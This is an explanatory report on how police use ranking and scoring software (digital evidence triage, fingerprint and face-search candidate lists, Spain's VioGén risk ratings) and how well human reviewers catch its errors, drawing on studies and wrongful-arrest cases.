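The researchers used synthetic messages, which Police Science magazine's *Innovations in natural language processing* describes as realistic and anonymised. Synthetic data makes a miss rate easier to calculate than with a real phone, because the people who create the messages can record which are abusive. But they can include only the kinds of abuse they think of. Simon Cullen, who led the project, said the models were "some way off" operational use.

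Another tool scans conversations for signs of narcissistic personality traits. The University of Huddersfield's *Hybrid AI tool unmasks hidden digital abuse to transform forensic investigations* reports that it cut a simulated case from more than 8,400 messages to 287. The university says this reduces manual review by over 92%, but that figure would be the same even if half the abusive messages were among the 8,100 or so that the tool left out.

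### Which items tend to rank low?

Ranking software generally gives high scores to items that resemble material people have already labelled. In the tests above, the triage tool found every file in its database but fewer than a third of the relevant items on the other devices. The ballistics system did best with the brand of ammunition it had on file.

By the same reasoning, messages in other languages, unusual wording and slang will probably tend to rank low, although this inference is based on how the software learns, not on miss rates from police cases. The Forensic Capability Network reports that its models could detect colloquial and subtle abuse, so software can learn such language when its makers provide for it. A nickname that two people invented for their victim is harder to learn, because it appears in nobody else's messages.

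Poor images give software less to match. In the ballistics study, operators had to correct the lighting by hand in 37% of the images of one type of mark. A blurred or badly lit picture from a seized phone may not be corrected by hand before the software scores it.

Models are also likely to miss offences that are rare in their training data. A model that has learned to recognise threats against women may give a low score to a message arranging a drug sale, even if the sale explains the threat. The Network plans to test its models on drug offences. The Huddersfield tool uses nine diagnostic criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, so it could miss an abuser whose messages show few of those traits.

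James and colleagues observe that many automated tools concentrate on incriminating evidence and leave investigators to look for evidence that points away from the suspect, which investigators in England and Wales have a legal duty to pursue. A message such as "Still stuck on the train" looks like countless others, and recognising that it matters requires software or a person with the facts of the case, including when and where the assault happened. Training the software on more threats would not help it find such messages, and training it on more alibis might not help much either, because alibis have so little in common.

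Software that ranks relevant items too low to be examined tends to repeat the error. NIST (2022), in guidance on digital evidence, notes that digital processes tend to have systematic errors rather than random ones. A colleague may catch a message that a tired officer overlooks, but running the same software again will usually produce the same ranking, and every force that buys it gets the same weaknesses. If a tool handles one language badly, the people who lose evidence will mostly be suspects and victims who speak that language.

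### Would people have found these items without the ranking?

Items ranked too low to be examined would often have gone unread without triage too, because examiners rarely have time to read everything. A fair assessment therefore compares triage with what officers would have read otherwise. Jusas and colleagues cite a critic who calls digital triage an admission of failure but recognises that nothing better exists for now.

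In the earlier example of a phone with 100,000 messages, reviewers who picked 5,000 at random could expect to see 10 of the 200 relevant messages and recognise 9. With the ranking, they find 162. An officer's hunch would do better than chance. If the officer read every conversation with the suspect's three closest friends, and those 5,000 messages included 80 relevant ones, the officer would find 72 at the same 90% sensitivity. The ranking finds more than this hunch does if its recall is above 40%. A good tool can easily exceed that, but the triage tool averaged only 40% on James and colleagues' five devices.

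Human searching is inconsistent, too. A 2021 study by Dror and Sunde, which Criminal Legal News summarises, found that background information could bias what digital forensic examiners observed, and that examiners typically showed low agreement with each other. The University of Warwick, in its description of an AI triage pilot with Dorset Police and the University of Leeds, says that manual scrolling and keyword searches can miss the subtle dynamics of abusive or controlling behaviour. Results may also vary from case to case.

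The comparison changes when officers could have read every message. At the pace in the Forensic Capability Network's test, a person reads 456 messages in a little over 20 minutes, so a cut-off is unnecessary and can only hide relevant messages. Reading 100,000 messages would take about 80 hours, or two working weeks. A force would not spend that long on a minor assault, but it might on a murder. If the reviewers stayed as alert throughout as they were for the top 5,000, they would find 180 of the 200 relevant messages, 18 more than with the ranking. The same tool, with the same recall, could therefore find many more relevant messages in the assault case but fewer in the murder case than officers would find without it.

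Reading everything also intrudes on victims' privacy. A phone handed over as evidence of abuse also holds medical appointments, family quarrels and private photographs. The Forensic Capability Network lists its models' ability to filter out irrelevant material as a benefit, because fewer strangers then read about the victim's life. Most items below the cut-off are best left unread.

An officer following a hunch can respond to what people say, which is one advantage over both the ranking and random reading. If the suspect in the pub case tells police he was on a train, an officer can take a few minutes to look up the messages he sent that evening, however low the software ranked them.

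## Do fingerprint and face examiners catch errors in ranked candidate lists?

People do review the candidates above the cut-off, and fingerprint and face searches offer some of the best measurements of how well they catch errors. In the main study of ranked lists, qualified fingerprint examiners very rarely accepted a wrong candidate, but they missed about a quarter of the right ones. Passport staff whose job is to check face search results were wrong about half the time, as were untrained people.

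An examiner checking a candidate list compares one mark or face with each candidate to judge whether both come from the same person, whereas a detective reading a suspect's messages must also work out what would count as relevant. These studies are therefore a better guide to how rankings and scores influence reviewers than to how well detectives understand what they read.

### Fingerprint lists in routine casework

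Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, inserted altered candidate lists into the ordinary work of 23 experienced fingerprint examiners, all qualified to give expert evidence in court. The examiners compared the prints through a secure website and did not know they were taking part in a study. This is a major strength of the study, because people may behave differently at work when they know they are being tested.

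The researchers chose 160 marks of medium or low quality and searched for each in a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints. Half of the marks got a list of 10 candidates and half a list of 20. Each list came in five versions. One lacked the true match, and the other four placed it first, just below first, well down the list or last. Different examiners received different versions, so the researchers could compare how examiners judged the same pair of prints in different positions. The examiners judged every candidate as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. Each made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

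The true match was on 1,832 of the 3,680 lists. Examiners missed it 502 times (27.4%), so their sensitivity was about 73%. If the software's recall were 90%, the search and the examiner together would find about 65% of the people sought. Slightly more than half of the misses were false exclusions, in which the examiner ruled out the person who had left the mark. The rest were "inconclusive" decisions, which are more forgivable when the mark is poor.

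| Position of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| 2nd of 10, or 3rd of 20 | 28.3% |
| 8th of 10, or 15th of 20 | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

Position in the list had no significant overall effect on these errors (p = .336; chance alone would produce differences at least this large about a third of the time). Examiners recognised a match in last place as well as one in first.

Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list than when the same print appeared lower down, and they made more errors in shorter comparisons. Dror and Wertheim found that the effect of position depended on the time spent (p = .007). When examiners were quick, they were more likely to miss a match below the top position than one at the top, and this gap shrank as they took longer.

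That is a plausible account of how a ranking could do harm, but it is weaker evidence than a difference in overall error rates would have been. The researchers turned to this analysis after the overall comparison found no effect. They controlled where the match appeared, but not how long examiners looked at it. Examiners may miss a match because they look too briefly, but they may also give up quickly on a mark that is too poor to compare, in which case they would have missed the match anyway. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that the link between time and errors is a correlation.

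### False identifications near the top

Examiners rarely identified the wrong candidate. They made 49 false identifications, or 0.09% of all comparisons. That percentage understates the problem because a mark can have only one match, so an examiner who identified the wrong person on every list would still have an error rate of only 6.7% per comparison. The 49 errors affected at most 1.3% of lists.

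The errors clustered in the first two positions. This could be because the software puts the closest lookalikes first, and they would fool examiners wherever they appeared. Dror and Wertheim reply that some errors occurred on lists where the true match, which should have been a better likeness, was further down. On the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, examiners made four false identifications, all in the top two positions with the true match below.

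But 37 of the 49 errors, including those four, came from lists on which the examiner had reported more than one match. Examiners knew that a list could contain only one, so these may have been misclicks. After the researchers excluded them, 12 false identifications remained. These still tended to be near the top, but too few were on lists with a true match to establish an effect of position on those lists (p = .10). The study is reasonably good evidence that false identifications happen near the top of a list, but fairly weak evidence that the ranking causes them.

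In two further experiments of about the same size, researchers altered the scores displayed beside the candidates. Making the high scores higher and the low scores lower had no significant overall effect on misses in either experiment. In the second, examiners missed more true matches when the researchers had shuffled the list (p = .004), but shuffling also tended to give the true match a lower score, so the effects of order and score are hard to separate.

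The third experiment again moved the true match between the top and bottom of the list, but it did not replicate the first experiment's clearest result. The match's position had no significant overall effect on misses (p = .884). Examiners did not look significantly longer at a match in the top position (p = .299), although they did spend longer on candidates with higher scores.

Summaries of this research simplify its findings. In the abstract of the journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) report that position affected false exclusions and false inconclusives, but they don't mention that this depended on how long examiners looked. Later papers often simplify the result further. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) write in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial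 Recognition Searches* that examiners more often called the top print a match, whether or not it was one. That is fair for false identifications, but examiners recognised true matches about equally often at the top of the list (73.8%) and at the bottom (73.7%).

The experiment may still understate the effect of ranking in practice. Its examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, while some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they make an identification. A low rank could do much more harm where examiners can stop early. The FBI's fingerprint units also compare fewer candidates per search than they used to.

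### Large databases find close lookalikes

Dror and Wertheim warn that their false identification rate might have been higher with a larger database. Suppose one person in a million resembles the offender closely enough to fool a careful reviewer. The expected number of such lookalikes in a search is:

lookalikes = people in the database × chance that any one of them is a close lookalike

If about one person in a million has a print very similar to a mark left by someone else, a search of 3,000 people will almost never find such a person, but a search of 30 million will find about 30. The software will probably put them near the top of the list, since it ranks candidates by resemblance. Dror and Wertheim give the example of the Madrid train bombings investigation, in which examiners wrongly identified a man whose print was remarkably similar to the mark. The system that found him could search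 tens of millions of prints.

A larger database is more likely to include the offender, but it also gives the reviewer more convincing false matches to reject.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on this harder task, using a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs. Commercial software picked the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. The other lists contained no true match. The researchers showed the faces in random order, so the study tests how well people check the software's selection but not whether a ranking influences them.

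In the first experiment, 36 students had unlimited time and answered correctly on 45% of lists for adults aged 40 to 47 and 39% of lists for children. The second experiment compared students and members of the public with two groups of passport staff, and allowed 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
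| Passport staff who review search results as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the passport staff, though of course without finding anybody.

The specialists did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as the other groups to say that nobody matched. Their expertise would probably do more to protect innocent people than to stop a reviewer from rejecting everyone on a list that included the offender.

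Years of service made no measurable difference to accuracy. The ordinary passport staff averaged eight years in the job but did no better than the untrained group. Accuracy among all the passport officers ranged from 20% to 85%, so a police force would learn far more about its reviewers by testing them than from their length of service.

In an earlier benchmark on police mugshots, face recognition software put the right person in the top eight in about 90% of searches. White and colleagues conclude that, under the conditions they tested, human errors would halve such a figure. The whole process would then find the right person in about 45% of searches.

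Police reviewers might do better or worse than this. They can often take longer than 18 seconds, although the students in the first experiment had no time limit and still got most lists wrong. Passport photographs are well lit and taken from the front, while a still from a security camera may show half of a blurred face. But the passport photographs were often taken many years apart, which made the task harder. True matches were also much more common than in passport fraud checks, where they are rare, and people tend to overlook what they rarely see.

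### Longer lists

Many police searches return more than eight faces. The FBI service that GAO audited returned up to 50. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested how list length affects inexperienced reviewers, then experienced ones. At least some of the lists included the person they were looking for. With 100 faces to look through, both groups found that person less often, picked wrong faces more often, and were slower and less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people whose first search failed often guessed.

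A longer list can therefore raise the software's recall but lower the reviewer's sensitivity. Suppose a list of 10 faces contains the offender in 85% of searches, and reviewers recognise 60% of the offenders they see. Then 51% of searches succeed. Lengthening the list to 100 might raise recall to 95%, but if reviewers then recognise only 50%, the success rate falls to 47.5%. These percentages are invented, and with others the longer list would succeed more often, so a force can't tell which length is better from the software's recall alone.

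### When the software gives an answer

Some systems not only list candidates but also tell the reviewer whether two faces match. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested in five experiments whether people improve on such a system. They recruited members of the British public online and showed them single pairs of faces rather than lists. Half the pairs showed the same person. Participants judged 84 pairs on their own and then another 84 with the system's answer displayed, while control groups never saw an answer.

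| System | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Accurate, and shows a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Slightly less accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Barely better than guessing | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

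The accurate systems helped people, but those who used a system always did worse than that system alone. In the first experiment, the system made two mistakes on 84 pairs. People who could see its answers made about 14, even though the researchers had told them how accurate it was. They overruled many correct answers and accepted some of the wrong ones.

Participants still did worse overall than the system that was wrong only on easy pairs, and they became less accurate on those pairs when it gave the wrong answer. This system should have been the best case for human oversight. On average, about 90% or more of people working alone had judged each of the easy pairs correctly, so participants only had to follow the system when they were unsure and correct it when the mistake was obvious.

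Encouragingly, the very poor system did not make people perform significantly worse, even when the researchers repeated the experiment and told them only that the system would be right on "most" trials. People seem able to notice when a system is bad, which is easier than noticing a good system's occasional mistakes.

The experiments undermine the assumption that a person who sees the software's answer will reliably catch its errors, but they don't justify removing the reviewer and accepting that answer. The real algorithm behind the experiments judged all 168 pairs correctly, so Carragher and Hancock had to choose which mistakes their simulated systems would make. The photographs were also fairly good. In a police search, the offender may not be in the database. A system that always returns its closest candidates will then return only innocent people, and someone has to be able to reject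 them all.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing a prior answer affects a person's judgement of whether two faces match. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper questionnaire with 12 pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person, and analysed the responses of 343. Some volunteers saw no prior answer. For the rest, each pair was labelled "same person" or "different people". The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the questionnaire, so the labels gave no useful information about whether the faces matched.

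Volunteers wrongly judged two different people to be the same person 25% of the time when the pair was labelled "same person", 17% of the time when it was labelled "different people", and 19% of the time when it had no label. The "same person" label also slightly increased the share of true matches that volunteers recognised, from 66% with the "different people" label to 72%.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. The labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces the same, but had no clear effect on their ability to tell faces apart. A reviewer could therefore study both photographs carefully and still lean towards the answer on the screen.

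Labels swayed volunteers just as much when they supposedly came from a person as when they supposedly came from a computer, even though volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications more often than a computer's (18% against 8%). This suggests that some apparent automation bias is a general willingness to go along with an earlier answer, which is a reason to keep a second examiner from knowing the first one's decision.

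### Random scores and invented criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka simulated a police face search more closely. They recruited 149 Americans online, presumably with no formal training in comparing faces. In each of two tasks, participants saw a real surveillance photo of a criminal suspect and three candidates whom a search had supposedly returned. The researchers had found the candidates by looking for similar faces online. All three were presumably innocent, so the correct answer was always "none of them".

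In the first task, each candidate carried a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the suspect from 1 to 7, then said which candidate, if any, had committed the crime.

| Random score | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 people who named someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

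The scores changed how similar the faces seemed but had no detectable effect on whom people accused, so the similarity ratings are not evidence that the scores led to mistaken accusations. The scores may not have affected accusations because all three sound high. A candidate with 84 might look promising to someone who would have dismissed a candidate with 30.

More worryingly, 74% of participants named somebody, even though the instructions let them reject all three faces. A list of candidates may lead reviewers to assume that the software has already found the culprit and that they only have to choose. Trained examiners might be more cautious.

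The second task replaced the scores with biographical details, again assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. This time 84 people (57%) chose a candidate. Of those, 51.2% chose the man with the criminal record, 26.2% the man in prison and 22.6% the Coast Guard veteran.

So a supposed criminal record influenced the choice of culprit, but a software score had not. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may sway people more than a number does, but they can't be sure because the faces also differed between the tasks. The first task showed only White men and the second only Black men, while most participants were White. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and bias tends to have more influence on harder judgements, so the faces may explain some or all of the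 difference.

About 22 people accused the man who had been in prison at the time, even though the information that should have ruled him out was on the screen beside his face. Stewart and Kukucka think that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the dates, and so may have mistaken his alibi for a criminal record. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check, so carelessness probably explains much of this. It would be unfair to assume that detectives read as carelessly as people paid $2.65 for an online survey, although a tired detective can also miss a date.

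### How much training do users have?

The specialists in White and colleagues' study are not typical of the people who run face searches. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 GAO report that found only 5% of FBI agents using the technology had completed formal training. Untrained users across seven US government agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

More training might help less than those figures suggest. In research reviewed by Stewart and Kukucka, training in face comparison brought small and inconsistent benefits. Experience can improve reviewers' judgement only if they learn which of their decisions were right, and a police reviewer who wrongly rejects a true match may never find out. White and colleagues' study can't show whether the specialists learned from working together and getting feedback or were good with faces to begin with.

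Accurate examiners are also not necessarily resistant to bias. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2019 experiment at a mock crime scene in which misleading background information affected experienced investigators and students equally. They know of no other study that directly compares how easily forensic experts and novices are biased, so the evidence that expertise offers no protection is limited.

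### Wrongful arrests after face searches

US police have arrested innocent people after a face search pointed to them. Robert Dillon, who sued in Florida in 2026, is the fifteenth such person, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. Most of the known cases involved Black people, though Dillon is white.

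Calculating an error rate from either count would require knowing how many arrests followed face searches. People who can prove that they were somewhere else are also more likely to be counted than people who were at home alone. The counts cover only false identifications and leave out cases where a reviewer overlooked the real offender on a candidate list, because nobody is in a position to sue over those.

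In several of the known cases, evidence against the match was easily available. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Seeing the problem took no skill in comparing faces, because surveillance footage showed, according to the Federation of American Scientists, that the suspect was not pregnant.

The police had what looked like a second piece of evidence against Woodruff. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, represents Robert Williams, whom Detroit police also wrongly arrested. The ACLU says the warrants for Woodruff, Williams and a third person, Michael Oliver, each rested solely on a false face match and a witness who had picked the person out of a photo lineup built around that match.

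A photo lineup that includes the software's match is a poor check on the software. The software has searched a large database for someone who looks like the offender, while the other five photographs may show people who look much less like the offender. The witness is then likely to choose the same person as the software, because of the same resemblance. An innocent suspect therefore faces a higher risk than the one in six chance of being picked at random from six equally plausible photographs. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

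A case in New York shows this can happen even when officers apparently follow the rules. A reviewer selected a man from the search results for a lineup, and the victim picked him out of six photographs, which gave police grounds to arrest him. The suspect was an Amazon delivery driver, but police did not ask Amazon about its employee, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. A police spokesman disputed that the department had made false arrests based on face matches. Police in Detroit and Indiana now need further evidence before they can put a face match in a lineup.

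Sometimes the first person to check a match does not work for the police. A bank investigator ran security footage of a fraud through a face search and sent Kimberlee Williams's name to police in Maryland, who obtained arrest warrants. Williams lived in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland and was celebrating Christmas with her family at the time, according to *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups. Travel or phone records might have cast doubt on the match more reliably than a second look at her face.

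In Dillon's case, the software reported a "93 percent match" with surveillance footage. Such scores normally measure how similar two images are, not the chance that a suspect is guilty. The chance that the images show the same person also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the offender was among them. Police arrested Dillon nine months after the incident, so they had time to check where he had been. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that prosecutors filed no charges.

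US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 after a facial recognition mistake. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

Written rules do not guarantee that anyone will look for contrary evidence. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. He alleges in a lawsuit that the detective relied solely on a face match, even though the police had a policy of treating matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the case proceed in November 2026,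 writing that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has yet to decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

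## Do police officers defer to algorithmic advice?

Spanish police usually appear to defer to algorithmic advice. They use a system called VioGén to rate how much danger a woman is in after she reports violence by a partner or former partner, and officers keep its rating about 95% of the time. In a Dutch experiment, however, officers trusted an algorithm's advice more when it agreed with what they already thought, which suggests they did not simply defer to it.

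Neither result shows how often officers notice that the advice is wrong. The advice was also simpler than a ranked queue. Officers in Spain received a risk level, and officers in the Netherlands were told where to wait for a fleeing offender. The evidence therefore shows how police treat algorithmic advice, but not how well they would search a phone for messages that the software had ranked too low.

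### How VioGén rates a case

When a woman reports an assault or a threat, an officer interviews her, looks for other evidence and fills in a form with 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon or has talked of suicide. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by an organisation that audits algorithms, describes the calculation. Each indicator has a weight, and the software adds up the weights of those the officer marks as present:

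score = sum of the weights of all indicators marked present

The total then falls into a band. In an earlier version of the form, the bands were:

| Score | Rating |
|---|---|
| Up to 9.35 | Negligible |
| 9.35 to 21.89 | Low |
| 21.89 to 34.72 | Medium |
| 34.72 to 45.28 | High |
| Over 45.28 | Extreme |

A woman rated at extreme risk gets 24-hour police protection. A woman rated low gets little more than follow-up calls.

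The designers wanted few dangerous cases in the bottom band and most of the most serious ones above the middle. They also wanted the number of women in each band to match the resources available to protect them. The rating therefore partly reflects how many women the police can protect, much as a cut-off in a queue of messages reflects how many an officer has time to read.

Officers can raise the rating but can't lower it, so the 95% figure may include cases where an officer thought the rating was too high but had to accept it. Raising a rating also creates work for colleagues who may already have too much. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*). When officers accept a low rating, they may trust it, or they may have nobody to send.

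The figure is also old. Spanish officials presented it to the newspaper as current, but Eticas traces it to a 2014 study, and the form has changed since then. Officers may well defer more now. Eticas cites research suggesting they relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic increased their workload.

Officers can also change a rating without a formal override, by changing their answers on the form. Suppose a woman's score is 21, just inside the low band. If the officer then decides that the man's behaviour does count as harassment, and that indicator is worth more than a point, the rating becomes medium. Official statistics could still record that the officer accepted the software's rating. Under the current rules, officers can fill in the form as often as they need to for up to 72 hours before the case file goes to court, and only the last version counts. British officers adjusted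 their answers on the Case Prioritization Matrix until the forensics unit accepted them, so it would be surprising if no Spanish officer had done something similar.

### The women rated at low risk

According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported being harmed again. The rating carries some information, since women rated low reported further harm more often than those rated negligible. But 14% is about one woman in seven, which most people would not call a low risk.

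The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after VioGén had assessed their risk. The software had rated the risk as negligible or low for 55 of them.

Lobna Hemid was one of the women rated low. Her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in January 2022, and she went home from the police station without further protection. He killed her seven weeks later. Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband had punched and choked her, received a rating of negligible in 2016. The judge who should have been a second check on that rating instead cited it, along with the husband's lack of a criminal record, when refusing her a restraining order. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death.

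A low-risk group this large will contain many of the deaths even if the tool is good, so the 55 deaths do not show that the software is useless. Suppose police assess 100,000 women and rate 84,000 of them low risk. If 2 in every 10,000 of these women are later killed, about 17 will die. If the risk is five times as high among the other 16,000, about 16 of them will die. More than half of the deaths are then in the low-risk group, even though the tool has identified a group at five times the risk. These rates are invented, but they give about 33 deaths per 100,000 women, close to the ministry's figure of 0.03%.

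Between 2015 and 2021, 87% to 94% of active cases were rated negligible or low. If the ratings were unrelated to who was killed, about 85 to 92 of the 98 women would have had one of those ratings. Only 55 did, so the software performed considerably better than chance.

It is hard to say how much better. The active caseload includes many women whose rating police have lowered after months without incident, so using it as the benchmark may make the tool look more accurate than it is. But women with high ratings get more protection, which presumably prevents some killings and makes the rating look less accurate than it was. The ministry adds that some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

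This objection is a better defence of the software than of the officers' review, because a sensible rating can still be wrong about a particular woman, and the officer is there to notice when it is. Hemid was tired and wanted to go home, and her neighbours and the staff of her children's school told The New York Times that police had not interviewed them, although the staff had seen signs of trouble. Six weeks before he killed her in 2021, Eva Jaular's former boyfriend stabbed a knife into the sofa cushion beside her and remarked on how well it stuck. VioGén rated her risk as low. An officer could have raised that rating, but the danger is much easier to see afterwards, and many women who were never attacked again must have told police equally frightening things.

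Sometimes the officer can't see the mistake either, because the victim's answers are incomplete. A woman from southern Spain, whom the newspaper calls Luz, received low ratings after repeated attacks because she was afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and she knew some of the officers. After she had worked with a lawyer who specialised in such cases, her rating rose to extreme. The software had added up the answers correctly each time, so somebody had to ask her better questions to expose the error, and scepticism about the algorithm would not have been enough.

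### A death in Benalmádena

People rated at medium risk can also get too little protection. In January 2025, a woman named Lina told police in Benalmádena, Spain, that her former partner was threatening her. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that she was rated at medium risk and that a court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later, on 9 February, she died in a fire at her home. Police arrested the former partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his own key.

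Lina was rated at medium risk, which required an officer to follow up within 30 days, and she died before the 30 days were over. One level higher, at high risk, the limit would have been a week. The BBC doesn't report whether the officer considered raising the rating. A police chief in Malaga said that something had gone wrong with the assessment, but that the calculation was usually adequate and only the killer was to blame.

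Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how VioGén affects police and court decisions.

### What VioGén 2 changed

The ministry has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, which came into use in October 2024, and a new protocol followed in July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The protocol, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), abolishes the negligible rating, leaving four levels, because the label appeared to mean there was no risk, yet some women who received it went on to suffer serious attacks. Police must reassess a woman rated low-risk within 60 days if a court has imposed protective measures, and within 90 days if it hasn't.

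Officers using VioGén 2 can still only raise the rating, and the protocol makes them responsible for the final decision. The protocol also states that the system neither learns from its results nor changes its thresholds as it runs. VioGén 2 therefore can't drift the way a tool retrained on its reviewers' decisions can, but it will repeat its mistakes until somebody changes the form.

Officers must now tell the woman her rating and the main indicators behind it. This may be one of the more useful changes, because she is often best placed to notice a wrong answer.

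Dropping the word "negligible" removes some false reassurance, but it doesn't make the software any better at telling women apart. The low-risk group is about as large as the two lowest groups used to be. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, gives the ministry's figures for the end of October 2026:

| Rating | Active cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | 83.7% |
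| Medium | 16,405 | 15.3% |
| High | 1,026 | 1.0% |
| Extreme | 20 | 0.02% |

A separate calculation, introduced in 2019, flags cases that could turn lethal. In October 2026, 14,037 cases carried this flag. Since only 1,046 active cases had a high or extreme rating, most of the flagged women's cases must have been rated low or medium. An officer can therefore see a low or medium rating and a warning of possible homicide on the same case. How officers respond when the two conflict would be worth studying.

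In March 2026, the regional government of Madrid asked for a review of the new system, VioGén 2, because three of the last four women killed there had a low rating (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). But 84% of all cases are rated low, so random ratings would also be expected to put about three of the four women in that category. Four deaths are far too few to show whether VioGén 2 does better than chance.

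### Why the acceptance rate can't settle the matter

Suppose software produces 1,000 scores, 50 of them wrong, and officers override 50 scores. The acceptance rate is 95%, as in Spain. The table shows four ways this could happen, assuming that overriding a wrong score corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error.

| How officers use their 50 overrides | Wrong scores overridden | Right scores overridden | Wrong scores after review |
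|---|---|---|---|
| They spot every error | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of their overrides are correct | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| They override at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |
| They override only right scores | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Officers with the same acceptance rate can be correcting all of the algorithm's errors or doubling the number of errors. If half of their overrides are correct, they introduce as many errors as they remove, so their review does not reduce the total.

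The relationship can be written as:

override rate = (share of scores that are wrong × override rate when wrong) + (share that are right × override rate when right)

Spain has published something close to the figure on the left side of the equation. Oversight depends on how often officers override the software when it is wrong, and one equation isn't enough to work out both that rate and the other unknowns. Encouraging officers to override more often wouldn't necessarily help. In the example, officers who overrode 200 scores at random would catch 10 errors and create 190.

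Researchers can measure this directly for fingerprints because they know who left each mark. It is harder to measure for risk ratings because it isn't clear what counts as a wrong rating. If the software predicted that 14% of the women it rated low-risk would suffer further harm, and 14% did, then it was right about the group, even though the rating looks wrong in the file of each woman who was harmed.

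The ministry could still learn a good deal from its own records by comparing women who had the same calculated score, but only some of whom had their rating raised by an officer. If the women with raised ratings later reported more violence than the others, despite the extra protection, the officers had probably seen something that the form missed. If they reported the same amount or less, the result would be ambiguous, since the extra protection might have worked. The system had recorded more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025. At an override rate of 5%, about 350,000 of those would be overrides, which should be enough to study.

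### The Dutch experiment

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested whether officers follow advice that conflicts with their own judgement. They sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch street-level officers in 2021 and analysed answers from 124. Each officer saw up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), giving 294 observations.

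In every scenario the offender was fleeing, and the officer had to choose between two places to cut off the escape. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had asked other officers beforehand which place they expected colleagues to favour. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, these officers expected the offender to head for the motorway. The system recommended the expected place in some cases and the unexpected one in others, and gave a reason for its advice about half the time. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

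| Advice | Trust without an explanation | Trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches officers' expected view | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Conflicts with it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted advice more when it matched the expected view (p = .003). They conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias and "do not blindly trust AI technologies".

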